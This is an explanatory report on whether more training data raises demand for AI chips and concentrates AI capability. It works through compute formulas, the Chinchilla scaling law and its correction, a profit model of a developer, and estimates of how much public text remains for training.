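# Does more data raise demand for AI hardware, and does that concentrate AI capability?

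## The argument and the terms it uses

Companies train large AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, by fitting them to huge collections of text, images and computer code. Training runs on specialised chips in data centres. Its main phase takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. Data and computing power (often called "compute") are therefore among the main things a developer needs, along with skilled staff.

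Many economists, AI researchers and policy writers think that data and compute reinforce each other, and that the companies already ahead gain most from this. Written out in full, the argument has five links:

1. **More data makes more compute worth buying.** A developer with more material to train on can make good use of a larger model and a longer training run.
2. **Developers therefore buy more hardware.** They order chips, or rent them from cloud companies.
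3. **Better models draw more use, and use yields more data.** People's chats, clicks and corrections become training material for the next model, and the cycle starts again.
4. **Rising demand for hardware puts compute in few hands.** Few companies can pay for chips and data centres on this scale.
5. **Concentrated compute means concentrated capability.** The companies with the most compute have the best models, and others cannot catch up.

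The argument combines claims from several fields, and nobody put it forward as a single named theory. The claim that larger datasets call for larger models comes from machine-learning experiments. The idea that users improve a product by using it comes from the economics of platforms, and *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a version of it, a "data flywheel", into a formal model of competition. Claims about who holds the chips come from other research. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, draws on the measurement of market concentration, the economics of supply networks, the political economy of concentrated power, and recent research on AI itself. An experiment on model size is not by itself evidence about market power, so the steps connecting these claims need as much checking as the claims themselves.

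The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of the same review, comes close to making the whole argument. Its experts wrote that "market leaders benefit from self-reinforcing dynamics that reward winners", because a big company can spread the one-off cost of development over more customers and train future models on data from the users of older ones. The report links data to compute in a different section, on environmental effects, where it says that developers enlarge their models roughly in proportion to the data available and that bigger models need more computation. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, describes the same cycle of users, data and performance, but is less sure where it leads. He describes a "concentration effect", from high fixed costs and large private datasets, and an opposing "democratization effect", from cheap AI tools that small firms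 can rent, and leaves open which is stronger.

Others doubt different links in the argument. Srnicek (2020), in *Data, Compute, Labour*, wrote that the monopolisation of AI is "not just – or even primarily – a data issue". He expects a few firms to dominate, but he attributes this to fixed capital and to salaries that only the largest companies can pay. A company with more compute can run more experiments and retrain its models sooner, which attracts users whether or not it started with more data. On his account, compute would concentrate even if the first link failed. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) disputes the last link. It argues that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, push prices down towards the cost of running a model, while the leading developers still have to pay for infrastructure and talent. If that is right, the biggest spender on compute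 may gain very little advantage from it.

### What happens in a training run

A language model is, in effect, a very long formula that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. According to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), three English words make about four tokens on average. The formula contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and their count, N, measures the model's size.

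Before training, the parameters have arbitrary values and the predictions are worthless. In each step of training, the computer runs a batch of text through the model and notes the probability the model gave to each token that came next. From these probabilities it calculates an error score, the "loss". It then works backwards through the formula to find which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes all those changes at once, and moves on to the next batch. D is the total number of tokens it processes this way.

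The loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 2.3 if it was one tenth, and zero if the model was completely certain. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, an early and influential study from OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) average this loss over many tokens. They note that the improvement must level off before the loss reaches zero, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A "scaling law" is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from a model's size, its training data or its compute.

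The amount of arithmetic in a run follows from a short count. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. To process one token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2N FLOP. Working backwards costs about twice as much, because, as the derivation in *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, makes explicit, the computer has to trace the error both to the parameters and to the inputs of each layer. That adds 4N. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token, and for the whole run:

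C ≈ 6 × N × D

The European Commission (2025) gives this formula, with worked examples, to companies that have to estimate their training compute under the EU's AI Act. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another, with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, takes 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The smaller model takes more compute because it was trained on eleven times as much text.

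A FLOP count can be converted into a number of chips and a training time. In another of its examples, the Commission assumes a chip with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second that achieves half of that in practice. One such chip would need about 16 years to train the 3.8-billion-parameter model, and a thousand would need just under six days. With twice the text, the developer would need either twice the time or another thousand chips.

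This is the arithmetic behind the first two links. The rule gives the amount of computation a training run needs, but it doesn't show whether the extra text improves the model enough to justify that computation.

The formula suits "dense" models, in which every parameter works on every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those N should count only the active parameters. The formula also leaves out some compute that grows with the length of the passage the model processes at once. More important for the argument, D counts all tokens processed, including repeats. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) defines D this way, as the total number of tokens processed during training. A developer that trains on the same library four times quadruples both D and the compute required, without adding any new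 text. Text counted only once is called "unique data", and a claim that "more data" raises demand for chips should specify which count it means.

### Training a model and running it

"Inference" means running a trained model, for example to answer a question or write a program. It needs only the forward part of the calculation, which takes about 2N FLOP per token, a third of the compute needed to train on that token. Inference continues after training ends, for as long as people use the product. Since 6ND divided by 2N is 3D, a model has used as much compute in inference as in training once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. The Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter model would reach that point after about 10 trillion tokens.

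Google and Meta reported in 2022, before chatbots became popular, that inference took 60 to 70% of the energy of their AI workloads, according to the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025. Since then developers have introduced reasoning models, which use more tokens because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains in capability increasingly to the extra compute used during inference and to "post-training", the more specialised training that follows the main phase.

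A developer can need more chips because it has more customers or because each answer takes more computation, even if its training data hasn't changed. A rise in chip purchases is therefore weak evidence that more data caused the increase.

### Four kinds of data

The word "data" covers several things in this argument. Public text is text that anyone can collect from the open web, either with a crawler (a program that copies web pages) or from a free archive such as Common Crawl. Use-generated data, which a company has only if it has users, is the record of what people do with a product, including their chats, clicks, corrections and the code suggestions they accept.

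Developers also buy data, or pay people to produce it. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) lists a deal between News Corp and OpenAI worth over $250 million across five years, and one between Reddit and Google worth $60 million a year. Mercor, which connects AI developers with experts who write new material to order, had reached $450 million in annual recurring revenue. Finally, developers produce synthetic data by running AI models, which uses compute. If a developer generates 100 samples for its own use and keeps the best ten, the European Commission counts the compute for all 100 towards the training of the new model.

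A single model can draw on all four kinds of data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text from sources that include crawled pages, licensed and private datasets, synthetic data, and chats and coding sessions from users who sent feedback or otherwise gave permission. The summary does not break the total down by source. The kinds can also overlap. Reddit's posts, for example, are a by-product of people using a website, but they are also readable on the open web, and Google pays for them.

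The distinction still matters, because the first link and the third are not obviously about the same data. Kaplan and colleagues ran their experiments on public text, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The third link, that use yields data, concerns chats and corrections. For the argument to be a loop, data from use has to make a larger training run worthwhile, as extra public text does, or improve the model as much in some other way. Gaining ten million users does not give a company more public text. Machine-generated data is a further complication, because a company with plenty of chips can produce more of it without relying on users.

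### What companies can share and what they cannot

Economists call a good "non-rival" if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everybody else. Data is non-rival in principle, as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas explain, although overuse can spoil it. Test questions, for example, lose their value once they leak into training sets. Two companies can train on the same encyclopedia at the same time, but a chip is rival because it cannot work on one company's training run while running at full capacity on another's.

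A company therefore cannot corner data simply by using it. To keep data from competitors, it needs a barrier such as secrecy, an exclusive contract or a legal right. Chat logs already have one because they are on the company's own servers. Licensed archives often do not. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas find that most licences are non-exclusive, so the owner can sell the same archive to several developers. Chips need no such barrier, because a chip that one company buys is unavailable to its rivals, at least until the factories make more. This is why the argument links data to concentration through hardware rather than directly.

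Non-rivalry can favour large companies, though, because they can get more out of the same text. A company that doubles its chips and its engineers does not have to buy a second copy of its dataset. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas credit the economists Jones and Tonetti with showing that it follows from non-rivalry. Srnicek warned that if governments made companies open up their data, the largest companies might collect more of it for free, while everyone else trained on Amazon's servers.

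Whether he is right depends on whether data and compute are complements or substitutes. They are complements if more of one makes the other more useful, in which case a shared dataset is worth most to whoever has the most chips. They are substitutes if one can replace the other, in which case the dataset most helps a company that could not have afforded enough compute to do without it.

A trained model is non-rival too, because its parameters are a file that costs next to nothing to copy. Even when a developer keeps the file secret, others can sometimes get part of the benefit through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the larger one's answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists distillation among the reasons why many projects now depend less on large central stocks of compute, but notes that it requires a stronger model to learn from and so cannot advance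 the frontier by itself. Copying and distillation weaken the step from concentrated compute to concentrated capability. Chips are still needed, since running a copy takes about 2N FLOP per token.

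## Whether more data makes more compute worth buying

A developer has reason to buy more compute if the improvement to its model is worth the price. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, so the improvement depends on how the developer splits the compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase should go into the model's size. They estimated that a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 5.5 times as large but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers worked this way for the next two years, and most of the largest models were trained on around 300 billion tokens regardless of their size.

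### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that the large language models of the time were too large for the amount of text they had trained on. The team, at Google's DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best way to divide compute between model size and training text. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and recorded which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and tried many model sizes within each. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because very small models had too few parameters to learn from all their text and very large ones could train on too little text within the budget. Third, they fitted one formula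 to all the results. All three methods indicated that, as compute increases, model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate.

Hoffmann's team attributed part of their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, which made training on less text look less effective than it was.

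Researchers call the formula the Chinchilla law, after the model that the team built to test it:

L = E₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

E₀ is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited text. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited text. Both shrink as N and D grow, but more and more slowly. The formula covers only text used once in training, because Hoffmann and colleagues never completed a full pass through a dataset. D is therefore both the number of unique tokens and the number of tokens processed.

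The published values of the five constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. The original fit implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter. That contradicted the team's other two methods, as well as the ratio of 20 that they had used for Chinchilla itself. One of the lead authors later confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected fit gives a ratio of about 20:

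L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Two DeepMind models show how the terms work. Gopher, the earlier one, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. According to the corrected formula, its limited size added 0.050 to its loss and its limited text added 0.132. Chinchilla took about the same compute but had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which makes the two terms 0.081 and 0.075 respectively. The total loss falls only from 2.00 to 1.97, but small differences in loss can go with large differences in ability. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

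### Compute-bound and data-bound developers

With a fixed amount of compute, every extra token means a smaller model. Adding text lowers the loss at first, but past a certain point the harm from shrinking the model is greater than the benefit of the text. At the best point, 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens would lower the loss by the same amount. If α and β are equal, and they nearly are, that happens at the same ratio of tokens to parameters whatever the budget. With 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20, and the compute for a balanced run is

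C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

A balanced model trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore has 500 billion parameters and takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Hoffmann and colleagues projected similar figures, with 11 trillion tokens and 3.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model of 520 billion parameters. If the developer doubles its text to 20 trillion tokens, the balanced model has a trillion parameters and takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, four times as much. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A balanced run of that size would train a model of 2 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens.

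Under Kaplan's older rule, the same doubling of text would have matched about thirteen times the compute, because the text needed grew only slowly with compute. Under the Chinchilla law, the best amount of compute rises much less as data grows, but a shortage of text is far more likely.

A developer with less compute than 0.3 × D² is compute-bound. It leaves some of its text unused, because training on all of it would require too small a model. More text of the same kind doesn't help this developer, so it doesn't make more compute worth buying. A developer with more compute than that is data-bound. It trains on all its text and uses the remaining compute to train a larger model.

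For the data-bound developer, the law shows how much more text raises the value of compute. All its text is in use, so the model's size is N = C/(6D). Putting that into the formula gives

L = E₀ + A × (6D)^α × C^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

and one more FLOP lowers the loss by

α × A × (6D)^α × C^(−α−1)

This gain rises with D. With α at 0.348, doubling the text makes the next FLOP 27% more useful, because the same compute can then train only a model half the size, and a smaller model improves more when it grows. In this situation data and compute are complements, as the argument requires.

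The fourfold increase in the example is how much compute the new text could absorb in a balanced run, but the increase worth paying for is much smaller. Doubling the compute cuts the gain from the next FLOP by about 61%, so a developer soon reaches the point where more isn't worth the price. If each further drop in loss is worth the same amount of money and the price of compute doesn't change, a data-bound developer that doubles its text would want at most about 20% more compute. That figure would be higher if revenue rose more steeply with quality, but under this law the rise would have to be very steep to bring the increase anywhere near fourfold.

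Compute remains useful when text runs out. The table shows the effect of giving the developer ten times the compute used in the balanced run on 10 trillion tokens, first with no new text and then with enough to keep the balance.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced starting point | 500 billion | 10 trillion | 3 × 10²⁵ | 0.041 | 0.037 | 1.895 |
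| Ten times the compute, same text | 5 trillion | 10 trillion | 3 × 10²⁶ | 0.018 | 0.037 | 1.872 |
| Ten times the compute, more text | 1.6 trillion | 32 trillion | 3 × 10²⁶ | 0.028 | 0.024 | 1.869 |

The extra text makes the improvement only about 15% larger. With a hundred times the compute, the difference would be about a third. A shortage of text matters little just past the border but increasingly more further out, because spending compute on a larger model doesn't reduce the 0.037.

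### How strongly the inputs depend on each other

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a producer, keeping its output constant, increases its use of one input relative to the other when that input becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other. It is zero if the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. Economists usually call inputs complements if the elasticity is below one and substitutes if it is above one.

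*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) calculates an elasticity of about 0.76 for the Chinchilla law. It defines quality as one divided by the loss above E₀. The elasticity is then 1/(1 + α) if the two exponents are equal, and the paper uses the average of the original exponents, 0.312, for α. The corrected exponents give an elasticity of 0.74.

This number is limited evidence about demand for compute because it relates parameters to tokens rather than compute to data. Compute is the product of parameters and tokens, so a developer that replaces parameters with tokens may not use less compute. The result is also partly built into the formula, since 1/(1 + α) is below one for every positive α. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, make this point about additive laws in general and add that computer scientists seem to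 have implicitly assumed that inputs are complements.

An estimate for data and compute would need experiments that vary the two separately. Li and colleagues come closer to this than most. They trained an image-recognition model on 500 classes of object, then trained it further on other classes in 80 settings, and fitted a law with separate terms for data, training steps and model size. More images hardly helped when the model had to tell two classes apart (the exponent on data was about 0.02), but helped a lot when there were 500 classes (about 0.44). But this was a small experiment on images, and the law was again additive. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas review the field and conclude that nobody has yet determined the elasticities between data and the other inputs.

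The additive form has another consequence. In the Chinchilla law, an extra parameter lowers the loss by the same amount however much text there is. The complementarity in the previous section's derivation comes entirely from the limit on compute. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked whether parameters and text also interact directly. They used 404 training runs from another team and 134 of their own, and found that enlarging both together lowers the loss by more than the two separate effects add up to. Their version of the law adds one exponent, k, to allow for this:

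L = E₀ + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

The newer formula cuts the average prediction error by a factor of between 1.5 and 3. Data and compute are therefore probably somewhat stronger complements than the Chinchilla law implies. The Chinchilla law's errors were largest for models that were very small or very large relative to the amount of text they were trained on, and a developer short of data trains models that are very large relative to their text. The figures in the table are therefore least reliable when the data shortage is severe.

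### How far the figures can be trusted

The amount of compute that a dataset of D tokens can absorb is 6 × D² divided by the ratio of tokens to parameters. A dataset of 10 trillion tokens would absorb 3.5 times as much compute at 20 tokens per parameter as at 70, the ratio implied by the faulty fit. An error in a curve-fitting program therefore changed the implied demand for chips by the same factor.

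The corrected ratio holds up under different readings of the original paper's parameter counts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) compared three readings, which differ by up to 15%, and found that the best ratio stayed near 20 on all of them. They conclude that developers can still rely on it. This supports the original experiments but doesn't settle whether the ratio holds in much larger runs. Videau and colleagues found that the best ratio from the Chinchilla formula moves away from their own estimate as compute grows, and that the two differ a hundredfold at the scale of the largest current models. Their estimate followed the measured trend more closely.

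Extrapolation is a problem even for someone who accepts the formula. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and fitted the Chinchilla law in the usual way. They then searched for other values of the constants that matched the data at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. A more thorough search usually narrows the range, but not always by enough. On artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75.

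Developers also depart on purpose from the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers who go far above this ratio have usually chosen to train a small model for longer so that it will be cheap to run. The smaller of the European Commission's two example models had 60,000 tokens per parameter. A developer that chooses 200 tokens per parameter can use only a tenth as much compute on the same text as one that chooses 20. It would need 32 trillion tokens rather than 10 trillion to use 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it becomes data-bound much sooner.

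Counting tokens also treats all text as equally good. Bilmes, Bhatt and Das (2026), in *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?*, selected good, random and poor subsets of a large image collection and trained models on them with different amounts of compute. Small good subsets gave better results than large poor ones at every budget. Models trained on the good subsets kept improving up to the largest budget, but those trained on the poor ones eventually got worse because they began to fit peculiarities of the training images. For the first link, this means more data can make compute more valuable only if the data is suitable. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a similar result for text from a team at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which found that higher-quality data favours fewer tokens per parameter. By the formula above, a good dataset would then absorb more compute than a poor one of the same length.

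All these laws describe the main phase of training. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), developers have published few scaling laws for reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Economists still use the Chinchilla law as their basic model, but it covers a shrinking share of what developers do with their chips.

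### A model of a profit-seeking developer

A model with lower loss doesn't necessarily bring in more revenue. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as scaling laws predicted, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this as a sign that economic value may not keep pace with scale. How much compute is worth buying also depends on customers and prices. Hao and Merrill account for both by modeling a single firm that trains a language model and sells its output by the token.

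The firm chooses three quantities: the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the number of tokens t that it sells. The quality of its model, q, is

q = min(a × N^α, b × D^β)

where a and b stand for how efficiently the firm's methods use parameters and data. "Min" means the smaller of the two. Quality is limited by whichever input is scarcer, and adding more of the other has no effect at all. This is the bicycle case, with an elasticity of substitution of zero.

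Each customer has a minimum quality below which the model is of no use to them. As quality rises, more customers are willing to pay, and the firm can charge more. The price per token is

p = ω × f(q) − δ × t

The constant δ reflects the firm's need to lower its price to sell more, and ω sets the scale of demand. The function f describes how the highest possible price rises with quality, and its shape depends on γ. If γ is −1, the price rises in a straight line with quality. If γ is 0, it rises with the logarithm of quality, so each doubling of quality adds the same amount. If γ is positive, it flattens towards a ceiling. Hao and Merrill treat 0 as a reasonable default, with a good deal of uncertainty.

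The firm pays only for compute. Training takes 6ND FLOP and inference takes 2Nt, and one dollar buys E FLOP. Its profit is

p × t − (6ND + 2Nt)/E

For any given model, the most profitable number of tokens to sell is (ω × f(q) − 2N/E)/(2δ), which rises with quality and falls with the cost of running the model. The firm also never pays for more parameters than its data can match, or for more data than its parameters can match, so it only has to choose the scale of the training run. If α equals β, then D = ρ × N, where ρ is a constant ratio of training tokens to parameters.

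If a firm is compute-bound, meaning it has more data than it can afford to use, its best training budget depends on hardware efficiency, E. In the default case, holding the firm's methods constant, the best model size, amount of training text and training budget in dollars can each grow no faster than E. In the most generous case, with γ at −1 and α at 0.3, size and text can grow as fast as E^1.43, and spending as fast as E^1.86. These are upper limits, not predictions. None of them depends on how much data is available, so more data cannot justify a larger budget for this firm, though cheaper computation can.

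If the firm has run out of data, its model size is D/ρ, and its training budget is

6 × D²/(ρ × E)

With ρ at 20, this spending is the dollar cost of 0.3 × D² FLOP, the border between the two cases. Spending now rises with the square of the data, which is the strongest form of the first link. It also falls as hardware improves, because the firm has the largest model its text can support and a better chip only makes the same run cheaper.

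Suppose that suitable text grows by 3% a year and that E grows by 37% a year, the rate that Hao and Merrill take from Epoch AI. The compute in the best training run would grow by 6% a year, but spending on it would change by a factor of 1.03²/1.37, or 0.77, so the firm should cut its training budget by about 23% a year. Text would have to grow by 17% a year to keep the budget level.

### Testing the assumptions

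The 23% fall depends heavily on the assumption of fixed proportions. Hao and Merrill defend this assumption by arguing that parameters and tokens are complements in the Chinchilla law, but their own estimate of 0.76 is much nearer to one than to zero. As the table above showed, a firm without new text can still improve its model under the Chinchilla law by enlarging it, and cheaper chips make that more attractive. If each drop in loss is again worth a constant amount, a data-bound firm facing the same growth rates has reason to use about 27% more FLOP each year, while its spending in dollars falls by about 7% rather than 23%. More data also raises spending less than in their model, with spending growing as roughly the fourth root of D rather than its square.

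Free data is another strong assumption. HarperCollins has licensed books for AI training at $5,000 each, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. If a book has 90,000 words, or about 120,000 tokens, that is about four cents per token, and 10 trillion tokens would cost over $400 billion. The compute for a balanced run on them would cost about $110 million, assuming that the chip in the European Commission's example rents for $2 an hour. Nobody buys text on that scale at that price, and developers get most of theirs for much less. But where a developer has to pay, text can easily cost more than the chips that process it, and price then limits how much data the developer can use. A firm can spend what it saves on hardware on more text, which would justify more compute, so its training budget might not fall. Or the cost of text might leave it with less to spend on chips.

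Hao and Merrill also assume that their firm is a monopoly, and acknowledge that competition could change its behaviour. A firm with rivals may train a larger AI model than a monopolist would, to avoid losing customers to them. But competition also lowers prices, which reduces the revenue that pays for training, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger. The assumption is a more basic problem for the wider argument, because an economic model with only one firm cannot show whether data and compute together cause one firm to pull ahead.

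The model excludes values of γ below −1, for which each improvement in quality would be worth more than the last. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described the value of linearly increasing intelligence as "super-exponential in nature", though Hao and Merrill point out that he has an interest in saying so. A developer that believes him, or that expects its models to speed up its own research, could still rationally spend more than any of Hao and Merrill's limits allow.

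### The comparison with actual spending

Hao and Merrill compare their limits with the growth of real training runs, using Epoch AI's estimates that each year training compute grows by a factor of 5, hardware efficiency by 1.37, and algorithmic efficiency by 3. The last estimate means that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. In the default case, the upper limit on the growth of training spending is 3 × 1.37, or 4.11 times a year. Because 5 exceeds 4.11, they conclude that training is growing too fast to be profitable unless γ is about −0.77 or lower, meaning that prices rise almost in proportion to quality.

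The limit applies to spending in dollars, since the model defines training cost as 6ND/E, but the observed figure counts FLOP. Each dollar buys 1.37 times as many FLOP every year, so when FLOP grow 5 times a year, spending grows only 5/1.37, or about 3.65, times. Epoch AI separately estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year. Both figures are below 4.11, so the comparison doesn't show that developers are overspending, even in the default case. It doesn't rule out overspending either, because Epoch AI's range for the growth of compute is 4 to 6 times a year, or 2.9 to 4.4 times in dollars, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that data on training compute has been scarce since 2024.

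Growth below the limit isn't necessarily profitable either, because the limit is loose. Hao and Merrill themselves expect that a tighter one is possible. When hardware is efficient enough that running the model costs little compared with the price of its output, the default case has a simple approximate solution. The best model size grows with roughly the square root of E, and the best training budget is

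α × ω² × ln(q)/(4δ)

so it rises only with the logarithm of quality. At the growth rates above, that is a small fixed amount each year and nothing like a multiple of 3.65. For such a multiple to be profitable, the same approximation requires γ to be about −0.8. This is close to the −0.77 that Hao and Merrill reached by comparing FLOP with dollars. Their conclusion, that current growth makes sense only if customers will pay almost in proportion to quality, may well be right within their model, although the comparison they offer for it is not valid.

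In the data-bound case, the gap is too wide for any of these corrections to matter. If a data-bound firm's text grows by 3% a year, the firm should cut its training budget by 23% a year with fixed proportions, or by 7% with the Chinchilla law. Its text would have to more than double every year for fixed proportions to justify costs that grow 3.5 times a year. Either the leading developers have not been short of data in this sense, or they have found ways to use more compute without new text.

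## Using compute to make up for scarce data

A developer that has no new text can still use more compute on the text it has. It can train on the same material several times, train several models and average their predictions, or use a model to write new training examples. All of this takes chips, so a shortage of data can raise demand for hardware. In the first link of the argument, demand instead rises as data becomes more plentiful.

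In the Chinchilla formula, the loss from limited text is B/D^β. A method that makes a dataset as useful as one with 1% more tokens lowers the loss by about 1% of β × B/D^β, and this gain is 29% larger for a developer with half as much text. Methods for stretching data therefore help most where data is scarce. But scarcity also makes an ordinary larger run less worthwhile, as the previous section showed, so the net effect on demand for hardware depends on how well the stretching works and how much compute it takes.

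### How much text is left

The usual estimate of the stock of public text comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study by Epoch AI. The study multiplies the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, by the plain text on an average page, about 7,000 bytes. At four bytes to a token, that comes to roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, the study puts the median at 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

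Much of this text is too poor to train on. They judged that developers could use between 10 and 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without much harm to the model. They then raised the estimate by a factor of up to five, because developers can train on the same text more than once. This gave an "effective stock" of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. On their figures, the unique usable text would be 50 to 200 trillion tokens.

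The stock of text grows slowly. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the rate at 0 to 10% a year, and Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, put it at about 7% in Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (2024). *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) uses 3%, and contrasts this with a fourfold yearly increase in the compute that developers use for pre-training, the main phase of training. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute grows fivefold each year. At that rate, balanced training would need about 2.2 times as much text each year.

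Earlier forecasts of when AI developers would run out of text were too early, partly because they underestimated how far compute can stand in for data. In 2022, the first version of *Will we run out of data?* predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. In April 2024, Stanford University's annual AI Index still included a forecast that this would happen within months, though Semafor reported that Epoch AI was already revising it. The original estimate assumed that good text was about half web pages and half curated sources such as books and scientific papers, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better than curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold. Others showed that models can learn from repeated text, which raised it by another factor of two to five.

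The 2024 version gives an 80% chance that developers will fully use the stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the central date. That date still looks reasonable for balanced training. A balanced run on the full effective stock of 300 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 54 times as much as Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. If training compute grows fivefold a year, runs would reach that size about two and a half years after Grok 4. Developers who train small models for longer would use up the stock sooner. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that training at five times the balanced level would exhaust it by 2027, and at a hundred times by 2025. Outsiders can't check this closely, because leading developers such as Anthropic no longer publish exact token totals. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the effective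 stock.

Some kinds of text run out much earlier. According to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. If the same share applied to the indexed web, it would contain about 7 trillion tokens of Chinese before filtering. A large collection of mathematical web pages that Kim's team used has 73 billion tokens. Pictures and video could add to the total. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that all media together might supply between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion effective tokens by 2030, but it was unsure how much pictures and video would help with reasoning.

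### Training on the same text again

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes over a dataset were nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text. Further gains were useful until about 16 passes and ended at about 40, in the summary by Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*. The 2023 law replaces D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data:

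D_eff = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. If R* is 15, four passes are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times as much, and the limit is 16 times, however many passes are made. Four passes would let training use about 15 times as much compute as a single balanced pass over the same dataset, because the model processes four times as many tokens and can also be nearly four times as large.

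Under this law, repeating data can become useless but never harmful. In practice, too much repetition does harm because the model overfits, meaning it memorises details of its training text that don't help it predict other text. Kim and colleagues saw loss rise after too many passes over the data, and point out that Muennighoff's team had removed most of the runs that overfitted before fitting their law.

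Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put the harm into the formula. They trained hundreds of models, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens and for up to 16 passes. Their simplest law is

L = E₀ + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The third term treats repeated tokens as if they were new. The last term is a penalty for overfitting. This penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its unique text. P is a constant fitted to the results. In a more flexible version, which fits better, each extra pass does more damage than the one before.

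For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2023 law gives a model of 950 million parameters and seven passes over the data, while the new one gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one reached a lower loss (2.88, compared with 2.96). A developer with plenty of compute and little text should therefore stop adding passes at some point and enlarge the model instead, even though larger models overfit faster.

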